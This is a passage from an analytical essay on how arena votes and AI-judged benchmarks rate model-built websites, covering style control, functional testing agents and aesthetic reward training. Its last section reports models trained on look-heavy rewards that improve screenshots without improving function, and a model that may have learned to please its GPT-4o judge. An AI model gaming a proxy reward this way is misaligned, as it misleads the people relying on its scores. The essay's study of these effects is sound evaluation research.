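In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied the method to 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, collected on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After controlling for the models and other formatting, an answer that was one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 rating points. The odds were 9.1% higher for the same lead in headers, 6.6% higher for lists and 3.5% higher for emoji. Code blocks made no detectable difference.

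When the team added length and several measures of language, the figure for bold text fell to 11%, or about 18 points. These percentages can't be compared directly with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference between two answers' counts rather than the relative difference.

Adjusting for formatting alone moved some models a long way in the rankings. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Yet the ratings before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.985, and the likely winner differed in only 5.3% of battles. Many of the 116 models have close ratings, so a small change can move a model past a dozen others. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 models at least ten places.

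Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks tested, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 with Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities. These benchmarks don't use votes, so the correlations should have risen if formatting merely distorted votes. All seven differences were small enough to be chance, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is worse, but it also doesn't support the idea that adjusting for formatting gives a purer measure of ability.

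An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 30.1% higher odds of winning when voters decided after one exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds after a longer conversation. People may rely less on appearance once they know more, but users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different requests or habits to begin with. A website arena could look for the same pattern by checking whether polish predicts votes less well among people who spend longer using the sites.

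Huang and colleagues ran a much smaller arena. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model to be an assistant, and people compared the resulting assistants with one another and with NVIDIA's own assistant built on that model. Without style control, NVIDIA's version scored 1,182 and the best agent-trained model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. With style control, they were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

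The agents then received the votes on their own models, trained further, and entered a second round. Huang and colleagues estimated the style coefficients separately for each round, using nearly the same four features as LMSYS.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
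| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Bold text had a sizable estimated effect in the first round and none in the second, while the estimated effect of length more than doubled. Voters' tastes probably didn't change that much within two weeks. The estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the first-round interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370. The sum of the four features' effects is much steadier, implying that an answer one unit ahead on all four gained about 118 points in the first round and 126 in the second. The overall effect of presentation is therefore easier to estimate than each feature's share of it.

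Style control removed less than half of the gain made by the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained. Between rounds, the model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its score relative to NVIDIA's assistant rose by about 305 points without style control and 172 with it. Part of the remaining gain may be a real improvement, because a 61-token answer leaves a lot out. Or the adjustment may have been too crude to remove the whole advantage of length.

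### An illustrative adjustment for websites

Arena doesn't appear to use style control on its website leaderboard. In the public dataset of Arena's past rankings, the text, vision, search and document leaderboards each come with and without style control, but the website leaderboard has only one version. In May 2026, Arena corrected the same four leaderboards for two other biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena's changelog has no entry about extending style control to websites, and neither does Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which has more recent entries, up to December 3.

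Arena may have good reason to be cautious about adjusting scores for appearance. In August 2025 it temporarily returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit after noticing that style affected search votes differently from chat votes.

The calculation would be easy, because LMArena's open-source ranking package includes a worked example of the style-controlled leaderboard that anyone with website votes and a measure of polish could adapt. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that model A leads model B by 0.4 log-odds, which is about 69 points and predicts that A wins 60% of their battles. Suppose also that a one-unit lead in polish adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning, and that A's sites have that lead over B's on average.

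adjusted gap = 0.4 − (0.3 × 1) = 0.1

A's adjusted lead is about 17 points, so it would be expected to win 52.5% of battles if the sites were equally polished. About three quarters of its original lead came from polish.

### Why the method is harder for websites

Most of the difficulty is in the 0.3 and in the "one unit". A short program can count the headers and bold passages in a chat answer exactly. Those counts don't measure how well a finished web page is designed, since a site with twelve headers isn't necessarily better designed than one with four. Code length is no substitute, because voters don't usually see the code and a longer program may have more working features.

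An arena would therefore need ratings of polish, from people or from an AI judge looking at screenshots. Arena's researchers did something similar with tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025). They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label chat answers from "very negative" to "very positive" and added the labels to the fit. Very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029 and negative ones −0.043, both much smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. After this adjustment, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose. The same method would work for visual polish if the labels were accurate.

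Inaccurate labels can cause errors in either direction. If the ratings contain a lot of random noise, the fit underestimates the effect of polish. For example, if only 60% of the variation in ratings from battle to battle reflected real differences, the estimated effect would be about 0.18 instead of 0.3, and A's adjusted lead would be 38 points instead of 17.

If the ratings partly measure function, the adjustment goes too far. This is quite likely with ratings based on screenshots, since a dashboard panel that is empty because something failed also looks unfinished. Even a perfect measure of polish leads to overcorrection if a model's ugliest sites also tend to be its broken ones. Suppose a one-unit lead in polish usually comes with better function worth 0.2. The fit would attribute both effects to polish, 0.5 in total, and A would end up 17 points behind B. A's lead could be 38 points,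 17 points or negative, depending on how well polish was measured.

Adding a measure of function to the fit as well would correct this second error. *DSArena* (2026) uses a similar approach for data analyses written by AI agents. Its fit includes features of how the analysis ran, features of the report, and a correction for position. For websites, the measure of function would have to come from tests of the same sites that people voted on.

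A model whose sites are always polished causes a different problem, because estimating the effect of polish requires votes on both more and less polished sites by the same model. If every site by A were exactly one unit more polished than every site by B, and all the other models were just as consistent, any split of A's 0.4 lead between strength and polish would fit the votes equally well.

In practice, a model's sites vary somewhat in polish, and the less they vary, the less precise A's adjustment is. With 10,000 votes between evenly matched models, the margin of error on A's 52-point adjustment would be roughly 10 points if differences among sites by the same model accounted for half of the variation in polish, about 22 points if they accounted for a tenth, and 48 points if they accounted for only a fiftieth.

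Chat models have strong stylistic habits. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds of winning by 29.1% when they ignored which model wrote each answer, but by 11.0% when they took it into account. Much of the larger figure arose because the models people liked also used more bold text. The websites each model generates may be even more uniform, since many models seem to have a house style, but I know of no measurement of this.

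A single coefficient can also hide opposite effects in different categories. Code blocks seemed to have no effect overall on Compar:IA, but they raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. Visual polish presumably matters more for a landing page than for a derivatives calculator. An arena could estimate the effect of polish separately in each category, but each estimate would rely on fewer votes and have a wider margin of error.

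The restyling experiment described earlier would avoid most of these problems because it would measure the effect of polish directly, however consistent each model was. An arena could then use that measurement when fitting scores, instead of estimating the effect from ordinary votes. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend the equivalent experiment for chat, with identical content in different formatting.

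### Whether design should be adjusted away

The main objection to adjusting scores for appearance is that good design is part of what people asked for. This is clearest in Arena's largest category of requests, sites modelled on a known product or interface. A model that correctly reproduces the grey bevelled buttons of a Windows 95 desktop has done part of the job. Adjusting the score as if the buttons were mere polish would remove credit for real skill, and would be unfair to a laboratory that had worked hard to make its model good at design.

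Even tone can be part of the request. Chen and colleagues found that very negative chat answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

Nobody can tell from the votes how much of the effect is skill and how much is bias. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or stronger models may organise their answers better. The same would be true of websites, since a model that lays out a page well may also plan its code better.

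The objection is a good reason not to replace the ordinary score, but a weaker reason not to publish an adjusted one alongside it. A company with its own designers will keep the model's code and discard its colours and fonts, so a lead that comes from those is worth nothing to the company, however much skill they took. An arena could also partly address the objection by adjusting only for polish that the user didn't ask for. The bevelled buttons would then count as a requirement, while a tasteful gradient on a tax calculator would count as polish. People would have to make that distinction for each request, and they would often disagree.

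The company should still be careful with the adjusted score, because it doesn't measure function. Adjusting for polish can correct for votes from people who value looks more than function or who assumed that a polished site worked, but it can't account for faults that voters missed.

In the earlier example of a working site against a prettier but broken one, the working site trails by 56 points if a fifth of voters find the fault and leads by 382 if all of them do. If the two sites were equally polished, the voters who missed the fault would split evenly between them, so the working site would get 58% of the votes and lead by 56 points. Even a perfect adjustment for appearance would therefore close only about a quarter of the gap between −56 and 382.

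RSI Arena shows why readers need to know whether a score has been adjusted for style. After the second round, Huang and colleagues arranged extra battles among three leading models. NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of its 65 battles against the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and lost 18, but the two are practically level after style control. Both results are right, but someone choosing an assistant to talk to will get its answers exactly as it writes them, and so should expect to prefer NVIDIA's.

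For websites, the ordinary score likewise measures which models' sites the arena's visitors prefer as delivered, which is what a florist who will publish the page unchanged needs to know. A style-controlled score would estimate which models' sites those visitors would prefer if all the sites were equally polished, which is closer to what the company with its own designers wants to know. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both because the difference between them shows how much a model's rank depends on presentation. To find out how often the checkout will record an order, the company needs someone to run the sites and test it.

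## Testing whether the sites work

A person or program has to use the running site to find out what works. A screenshot of an online shop shows the checkout button but not what happens when someone presses it. The source code may contain a correct function for placing an order, but customers can't use it if no button calls it or if an error on the first page stops them from reaching the checkout.

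Two benchmarks from 2026 show that a page can look right in a screenshot and still not work properly. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* covers 103 pages and 871 actions that a user can take on them. The six models tested reproduced the pages' looks much better than their behaviour. For *I-WebGenBench*, models built 201 interactive scientific pages. The models reliably produced interfaces that looked complete, but struggled to make them respond coherently.

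In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding faults in web apps, reading the code and using the app. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build 102 apps, and then drew up a list of confirmed faults. Their published percentages imply that 79 apps had at least one fault and 23 had none. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36 out of 100 for finding the faults when it only read the code, and 43 when it could also operate the app in a browser. Much of the code looked suspicious but caused no trouble when it ran. From the code alone, the model wrongly reported faults in all 23 fault-free apps, compared with 12 when it used a browser.

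The first automated tests of generated sites were simple. For *WebGen-Bench*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote 647 test cases, each with an action and an expected result, and had an AI agent carry them out in a browser. The best system at the time passed 27.8%. In a later project, *WebGen-Agent* (2025), one model ran these tests and another graded the sites' appearance. In *ArtifactsBench* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, an AI judge uses a checklist to score the code and three screenshots taken before, during and after a scripted interaction. The resulting ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, but three screenshots can miss much of a long game or a multi-step form.

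### Exploring a site until its code has run

A different team at Tencent built *WebCraftBench* around methods from software testing. Its 369 requests come from real traffic on Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena. Half are no longer than 105 characters, and nearly two thirds leave something unspecified. Each of 17 models built a site for every request, for a total of 6,273 sites. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, the company's own coding agent, and the others ran in Claude Code, so some differences between models may come from these tools.

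Before a site is tested, a program adds a counter to every JavaScript statement in it to show which parts of the code have run. The share that has run is called code coverage. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then uses the site for up to 100 steps, looking for features and trying unusual inputs. It doesn't see the code or the list of requirements. If three actions in a row run no new code, another language model reads the code that hasn't run yet and suggests what to try next.

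Suppose the agent is testing the chess game, where the button for the computer opponent does nothing. If the game contains code for the opponent but the button isn't connected to it, that code never runs, and the suggestions would lead the agent to look for the opponent. Coverage wouldn't reveal the missing checkmate rule, because there is no checkmate code to run. It also wouldn't expose a wrong total in an accounting tool, because the faulty calculation runs and counts as covered.

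The suggestions helped somewhat. On 360 sites by Claude Opus 5, they raised median coverage (the share of a site's functions that ran) from 91.9% to 94.3% and lowered the share of sites with less than 90% coverage from 39% to 28%. Sites that stayed below 70% typically had a fault that blocked everything behind it, such as an error on the entry page.

A program then condenses the recording into a graph of states. It merges pages that differ only in details such as the time on a clock and links the remaining states by the actions that lead from one to another. The AI judges can use this graph as a map of the site.

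Claude Opus 4.8 judges looks from up to five varied screenshots, and usability from the record of actions and the graph. For each, it first argues for the site's strengths, then lists its defects, then checks both accounts against the evidence and gives a score out of 5. It does the final step five times. The team drops the highest and lowest scores, averages the other three and multiplies by 20. Scores of 2.4, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 4.5 would give 62 out of 100.

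Requirement alignment is measured separately. Three language models drafted a checklist for each request, and people validated the merged version. The checklists contain 5,088 items, of which 2,706 cover functions, 1,447 cover content and 935 cover requested appearance. A judging agent searches the recording and marks each item as met or not. It must cite evidence from the running site to mark an item as met, so code that never ran does not count.

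The three scores have very different spreads, so the team standardises them before combining them:

standardised score = (model's average − average of all models) / standard deviation across models

Looks, usability and alignment each make up a third of the total. A model with a total of zero is average for this group of 17, however good or bad its sites are.

### How often good looks go with good usability

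Scores for looks and usability had a correlation of 0.85 when averaged for each of the 17 models, but only 0.36 across individual sites. An average over 369 sites mostly reflects a model's general strength, which raises both scores, while a single site can easily have an attractive front page and a form that loses what people type.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better-looking of two randomly chosen sites is also the more usable one about 62% of the time, so a voter who guesses usability from looks will be wrong in nearly four cases out of ten. Under the same assumption, when two models' average scores are compared, the model with the better-looking sites also has the more usable ones about 82% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to arena battles, where both sites answer the same request. Random error in an AI judge's scores for single sites also lowers the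 measured correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.36.

The two correlations help explain how votes could reward looks and still produce a mostly sensible ranking, since a model that makes attractive sites usually makes usable ones too. This relationship is much weaker among the best models. For the eight with above-average totals, the published scores for looks and usability have a correlation of only about 0.22. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and correlations usually shrink when the models being compared are more alike. The weaker correlation still matters because most leaderboard readers want to compare the leading models.

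### Agreement with human votes

Tencent's ranking of the 17 models correlated at 0.890 with Code Arena's front-end leaderboard of September 10, 2026. The team observes that the two rankings sort the models into broadly the same four tiers, of five, five, four and three models. Agreement on the tiers could account for the whole correlation, since two rankings with identical tiers but random order within each tier would have an expected correlation of 0.93. The result is therefore good evidence that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that its order for the top five matches the voters' order.

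The team also compared individual sites in the 197 battles with reviewed votes from its internal arena. The site with the higher total won the vote in 85.3% of them, and won more often when the totals were further apart.

| Difference between the two sites' totals | Battles | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
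| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

The one disagreement in the last row was over a Sudoku game. One site had a polished, coherent page, but its game crashed after the player entered it. The other had a sparser page and a working puzzle. The voter chose the game that crashed, and the reviewers evidently let the vote stand. *WebCraftBench* gave the working puzzle a much higher total.

The team accepts that the vote alone doesn't show how the voter weighed looks against reliability. The voter may have wanted only a design, or may never have started a game. A voter who saw the crash may have taken it for a temporary glitch because the rest of the site looked well made.

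People may choose polished, broken sites more often than this one case in 50 battles suggests. The total includes looks, so a polished, broken site and a plain, working one will often have similar totals. Most of these battles would then fall in the first row of the table, where agreement was lowest. The Sudoku battle reached the last row only because the working site led by enough in usability and alignment to outweigh its plainer design. The team doesn't describe the 17 disagreements in the first row.

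For the same reason, 85.3% agreement doesn't show that voters care mainly about function. If they partly reward looks, a total score in which looks count for one third will match their votes better than a pure measure of function would. Comparing the votes with each of the three scores separately would be much more informative. Tencent has the data to do this but hasn't released it, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

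### The ranking without looks

The published scores do allow a simpler check, which is to average usability and alignment and leave out looks. The table gives the standardised scores of the top eight models, with ranks among all 17 in brackets.

| Model | Looks | Usability | Alignment | Published total | Total without looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 1.33 (1st) | 1.28 (1st) |
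| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.24 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 1.08 (2nd) | 0.50 (7th) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.97 (3rd) | 1.06 (4th) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.59 | 1.03 | 1.28 | 0.97 (4th) | 1.16 (2nd) |
| Hy4 preview | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.91 (5th) | 1.11 (3rd) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.26 | 0.76 (6th) | 1.05 (5th) |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 (7th) | 0.86 (6th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.47 (8th) | 0.34 (8th) |

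GPT-5.6 Sol falls from second place to seventh. Its sites were by far the best-looking, but it ranked sixth for usability and eighth for alignment. It was slightly below average even at meeting users' stated requirements for appearance.

Including looks changes one model's rank a great deal, but no other model moves more than two places. The rankings with and without looks have a correlation of 0.95 across all 17 models.

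Sol also falls to seventh if the average combines usability with the functional requirements alone, leaving out content and requested appearance. Tencent had a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, score the same recordings, and Sol is seventh again when the average is recalculated from Gemini's scores. But the gaps are much smaller with Gemini as the judge. Sol is about 0.22 behind second place, compared with 0.66 with Claude.

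The raw differences in alignment are small. Sol met 95.4% of the functional requirements, Kimi K3 96.9%, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on this measure, 97.6%. With about seven functional requirements per request, Sol would miss one more than Kimi K3 on roughly every ninth site. Their usability scores are also close, at 64.7 out of 100 for Sol and 65.6 for Kimi K3.

Standardising makes these gaps look larger because most of the raw alignment scores are close to the maximum. One standard deviation is about 2.8 points for functional requirements and 6.9 points for looks. Sol's sites nearly always do what people asked, though someone who sees only the standardised scores might think they often fail.

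On the other hand, a real difference can look trivial when both scores are close to 100%. Sol missed 4.6% of the functional requirements, nearly twice the 2.4% that Claude Opus 4.8 missed. That ratio matters more than the two-point gap to a company that has to find and repair every missing feature.

### Judging from a recording of the site in use

*Cookie-Bench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores function and looks separately. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, tested 13 models on 1,000 requests, ranging from company homepages to physics simulations. An AI judge first gives each site provisional scores based on a screenshot, the source code and any error messages. An agent then uses the site while the system records video, sound and a screenshot of each step. The site pauses while the agent thinks, so that games don't continue without its input.

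The agent is told to report what happens without judging it. After the session, the judge looks for faults in the recording and adjusts the provisional scores. Yang and colleagues delayed this judgment so that an early verdict would not bias how the judge saw everything later, much like the halo effect in people. When the judge scored the site during the session instead, its agreement with people about which site was better overall fell from 61.6% to 40.6%.

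In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 built a game in the style of Super Mario. The judge provisionally gave it 8 out of 8 for function because the code seemed complete, then lowered the score to 7 because the recording showed that the character's jump was too short to clear the first gap. Losing one point seems lenient if no player can get past that gap. But the jump may have been too short partly because of how the agent pressed the key. In many games of this kind, a short press makes a short jump. The agent is told that most games require holding a key down, but it is allowed to press the key several times instead.

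Yang and colleagues tested the system by having people judge sites that four models had built for 132 requests. In a pilot, they found that people could compare two sites more easily than they could score one for function or looks, so they had people rank the sites for overall quality but rate function and looks with a rubric. The system agreed with people on 52.9% of pairs for function, 54.6% for looks and 61.6% for overall quality. These results are modest, although guessing would probably score below 50% because agreement on a tie counts as a match.

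The recording helped the judge most in assessing function. With only the code and one screenshot, agreement on function fell to 32.1%. For simulations, the judge without video agreed with people on 73.4% of pairs for looks but only 46.7% for function. Yang and colleagues explain that a screenshot of a simulation often looks complete even when the physics doesn't respond to the user. An arena voter who only glances at a simulation sees little more than that screenshot shows.

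Including looks in the score can change the order of the models, as it did in Tencent's results. When models built React apps with an agent's tools, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 83.3 points overall, and Opus 4.6 was second with 80.0. For interactive pages, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on function, 87.8 to 85.8, but much lower on looks, 84.7 to 94.1. The difference in function could easily be noise. When the models wrote a single HTML file, Opus 4.7 was ahead on function as well.

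Neither benchmark can show whether a shop's checkout records an order, because Tencent's tests cover only the front end and Baidu instructs the agent to assume that databases, logins and payments work.

The benchmarks also score untested features differently. Baidu instructs its judge not to deduct points for features the agent didn't try, so an untested button can keep its credit from the code and the screenshot. This resembles a voter's assumption that a visible button works. Tencent's alignment score avoids this problem because it requires evidence from the running site, but it may count a working feature as missing if the agent never found it.

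### What AI testers overlook

In *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web apps and measured how many of them AI agents found. They derived the 26 kinds of fault from real bug fixes. To confirm that each fault was visible, they ran the same actions on versions of the app with and without it. Each agent could take up to 300 actions per app and got no hints about what might be wrong.

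The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, brought the relevant part of the app onto the screen for 94.7% of the faults but reported only 72.6% of them. The same model with a simpler set of tools reported 42.1%, and the weakest of the seven agents reported 6.3%. All seven missed the same 18 faults.

Some agents triggered a fault and failed to recognise it, a mistake human voters could easily make too. One clicked on a contact called Alex John, was taken to Taylor's chat, and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and reported that the tool worked normally. A third saw a window stay open after it had created an item and assumed the window was meant for adding several items at once.

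Other faults appear only after a particular sequence of actions. In one app, the "Create" button stopped working once someone had typed in the search box. None of the agents with the simpler tools found a fault of this kind, and they seldom triggered one. A tester who knows what to check can be much quicker. In a chess app, for example, the fastest checkmate takes only two moves by each player, so an agent that sets out to test the checkmate rule can do it in a few clicks, while one that just plays chess may run out of steps first.

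The best agent found 85% of display faults, such as a cut-off menu, but only 64% of faults in how an app responds. This difference can favour models whose sites look good, even if the agent has no preference for attractive design. Suppose model A's sites have 2 display faults and 10 response faults, while model B's have 8 display faults and 3 response faults. A has more faults, 12 to 11. But at those detection rates, the agent would report about 8.1 faults for A and 8.7 for B, so A would seem slightly better.

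Human testers also overlooked a substantial number of faults that AI agents found when Hong and colleagues compiled their list. However, agents are better at detecting that an app is faulty than at identifying its faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly failed nearly every faulty app but scored only 38 out of 100 for finding the faults, so an agent can reach the correct verdict on a site for the wrong reasons.

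Agents also mistake their own failures for the site's, as one did in the WebDevJudge tests when it couldn't find a button that was on the screen. These mistakes make up a larger share of the reported failures when nearly everything works. If a model's sites meet 98% of their requirements and the agent wrongly fails 2% of the requirements that are met, about half of the reported failures are the agent's errors.

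Tencent's two judges differed by more than that. Working from the same recordings, Claude marked an average of 6.3% of functional requirements as unmet and Gemini marked 3.4%. They still ranked the models almost identically (their totals had a correlation of 0.980), so their differences mostly affected all models alike. But both judges relied on what one agent had done on each site and couldn't see faults the agent never triggered, so their agreement doesn't show that the agent tested the sites well.

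AI judges may also favor polished sites, as people do. Yang and colleagues warn that automated evaluators may reward polish over accessibility and robustness. In Tencent's results, the scores for looks and alignment correlate at 0.32 across individual sites. This could be because models that produce better designs also implement features better, or because attractive screenshots lead the judge to give higher alignment scores. The usability score should be less affected, because the judge bases it on the record of actions and not on the screenshots chosen for judging looks.

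High agreement with human votes doesn't show that an AI judge is unaffected by polish, because a judge swayed by polish in the same way as people will agree with them more often. A better check would be to repeat the restyling experiment described earlier with AI judges in place of voters. If polish doesn't sway the judges, their scores for requirement alignment should stay about the same, except on any requirements about appearance. Neither Tencent nor Baidu reports trying this.

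A site's appearance can't influence the result of a simple scripted test. For *I-WebGenBench*, a program applies standard actions to the controls on a page and records whether the page responds. But a script that checks only for a response will pass a calculator that draws the wrong curve. To catch that error, someone has to specify the right answer, as Lu and colleagues did for their 647 test cases, or leave the decision to a judge that can make mistakes.

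Anyone who asks an AI agent to test a site should also tell it to open the site. When researchers removed that instruction in *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna used a browser on only 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6, although the browser was always available. They read the code and ran commands instead. Luna's pass rate fell from 42.0% to 39.5%, and GLM's from 43.5% to 31.5%.

Repairing a fault seems to be much easier for an agent than finding it. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Code its own reports of the 69 planted faults it had found, and it fixed 67 of them. Its other two repairs were arguably valid but differed from the original app. In one, it made a "Reserve" button that had done nothing scroll down to the list of rooms, whereas the original button opened the checkout.

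## Training models to produce better-looking sites

If training can make a model's sites look better without making them work better, a developer could climb a website leaderboard without improving their code. Three studies from 2026 trained models to make better-looking pages and measured at least some aspect of function before and after. Looks and function both improved when the training rewarded both. When it rewarded only looks, function did not change in one study, and in another the model mostly stopped building working charts.

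All three used reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same request, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. How strongly it does so depends on how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts at a chess game get the same reward, training doesn't favor the one that detects checkmate.

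### What the rewards measure

*WebRenderBench* (2025) lists three common kinds of reward for interface code: similarity to a target design, code quality and function, and the preferences of people or an AI judge. Rewarding looks takes much less work than rewarding function, because an AI judge can score a screenshot in one step, while a functional test needs an agent to click through the site. *ReLook* (2025) uses an AI model's screenshot scores and some formatting rules, because front-end code lacks the small automatic tests that programmers write for other code. A developer could easily end up rewarding mostly looks, even with no interest in leaderboards.

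*The Verification Horizon* argues for checking both, since a page whose code runs without errors can still have poor design, broken animations or controls that do the wrong thing. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, did check both, but gave them very different weights:

reward = 0.1 × code check + 0.8 × screenshot score + 0.1 × interaction score

The code check applies rules for valid HTML, and a page that breaks one gets an overall score of −1. For the screenshot score, GPT-5 grades an image of the whole page out of 100, with 40 points for matching the request, 30 for aesthetics and 30 for structure. For the interaction score, an agent running on GPT-4o tries up to three important elements and counts how many respond correctly. Xiao and colleagues set this low limit because such agents often fail.

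One published example, an expense tracker whose "Add Record" button did nothing, earned a reward of 0.596. Its screenshot scored 81, and one of its other controls worked. A personal website that looked normal got −1 because two sections of its code shared an internal label. Judging by the published examples, one more working element adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as six extra points for the screenshot. When two attempts look almost equally good, the one with more working elements can therefore still earn the higher reward.

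Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, trained a model to build whole multi-page websites. They decided against using agents during training because of the cost and the agents' unreliability. A site that fails to build gets zero, and any other site gets

reward = looks (0 to 5) + 0.1 × no errors + 0.1 × reasoning format

GPT-4o uses screenshots to score the site's appearance, and it can give some credit for features that seem to be there. The "no errors" term is 1 if the site's logs contain no errors and 0 otherwise. The last term is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in the required format. A button that isn't connected to anything logs no error, so the dead button in the chess game would count as working under this reward.

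*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers slides, posters and dashboards written as web code. An image generator first draws a picture of the requested page, and the code model uses it as a guide to layout and style. Training uses seven rewards. Six come from programs that check whether the page displays, contains the required text, fits its canvas, has the right data in its tables and charts, and resembles the picture in its text positions and empty space. For the seventh, an AI judge checks the page against about 14 yes-or-no design questions, and the reward is the share that the page passes.

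Gao and colleagues calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then average them. Suppose attempts typically differ by 0.4 in correct text but by 0.04 on the design questions. Adding the rewards would make text count ten times as much as design, while averaging the advantages makes them count equally. Compared with adding the rewards, averaging the advantages raised the score for looks from 70.7 to 75.8 and left the score for correctness about the same.

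### Gains when the reward covered both

The table compares each model before any of the training with the finished version. The looks scores are out of 100, except for WebGen-R1's, which is out of 5.

| Model | Looks | Function | What counted as function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues' smaller model | 73.3 → 81.9 | 0.67 → 1.04 | Elements per page that worked when an agent tried them |
| WebGen-R1 | 2.73 → 3.94 | 1.6% → 29.2% | Success in an agent's browser tests |
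| AesCode-8B | 44.7 → 75.8 | 59.1 → 90.1 | Correct text, fit, tables and charts |

Function rose in every row, but not at every stage of training. Xiao and colleagues trained their models in two stages. In the first, the models copied examples, including 200,000 web pages for which GPT-5 had looked at two versions and chosen the better one. This raised the smaller model's screenshot score from 73.3 to 78.1 but lowered its number of working elements from 0.67 to 0.62. All of that model's gain in function came from the second stage, reinforcement learning. The larger model started out much weaker and improved on both measures in both stages.

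Training also made the smaller model worse at ordinary programming. Its score fell from 32.5 to 19.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 86.8 to 73.5 on the simpler MBPP. Xiao and colleagues call this a conscious trade-off. These problems have little to do with whether a web page's buttons work, but the drop is another reason not to treat a website score as a sign of general coding ability.

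Most of WebGen-R1's gain in function came from copying too. After the model learned from 600 websites written by GPT-4.1, its success rate was 20.1%, and reinforcement learning added nine percentage points. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect on the share of sites that displayed without execution errors, which rose from 31% to 96%. That is a real improvement, since an arena voter would notice a blank page, but it doesn't show that anything on the page works.

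The browser tests also cover appearance. One checks whether a site has the requested honeydew background and dark olive green components. Jiang and colleagues report results separately for different kinds of test.

| Model | Tests of design | Tests of features |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% |
| WebGen-R1 | 54.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 36.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9% | 46.5% |

WebGen-R1 came fairly close to GPT-5 on design but had less than half its success rate on features. Among the 16 models tested, WebGen-R1 ranked first for looks and eighth for function. A ranking based on looks alone would have put this small model ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose overall success rate was nearly twice as high. The lead in looks was slim, at 3.94 to 3.90. GPT-4o scored the sites' looks in both training and testing, so WebGen-R1 may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly.

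Giving more weight to a poor measure of function doesn't necessarily help. When Jiang and colleagues increased the weight on error-free logs, the success rate tended to fall, at least when the reasoning term had little weight, possibly because a site with fewer features has fewer chances to produce an error.

AesCode has the largest gain but the narrowest measure of function. A program checks whether a dashboard's chart contains the right numbers, but nobody tests whether a filter changes them. The training rewards also included the three checks used to compute the score, so a big improvement on them is expected.

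### When the reward left function out

Xiao and colleagues also varied the weights. Each run lasted 150 steps and started from the model that had finished the copying stage. They kept the code check's weight at 0.1 in every run, so they never tested removing it.

| Weight on screenshot | Weight on interaction | Screenshot score | Working elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before these runs | | 78.1 | 0.62 |
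| 0 | 0.9 | 78.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 79.9 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 80.5 | 0.63 |

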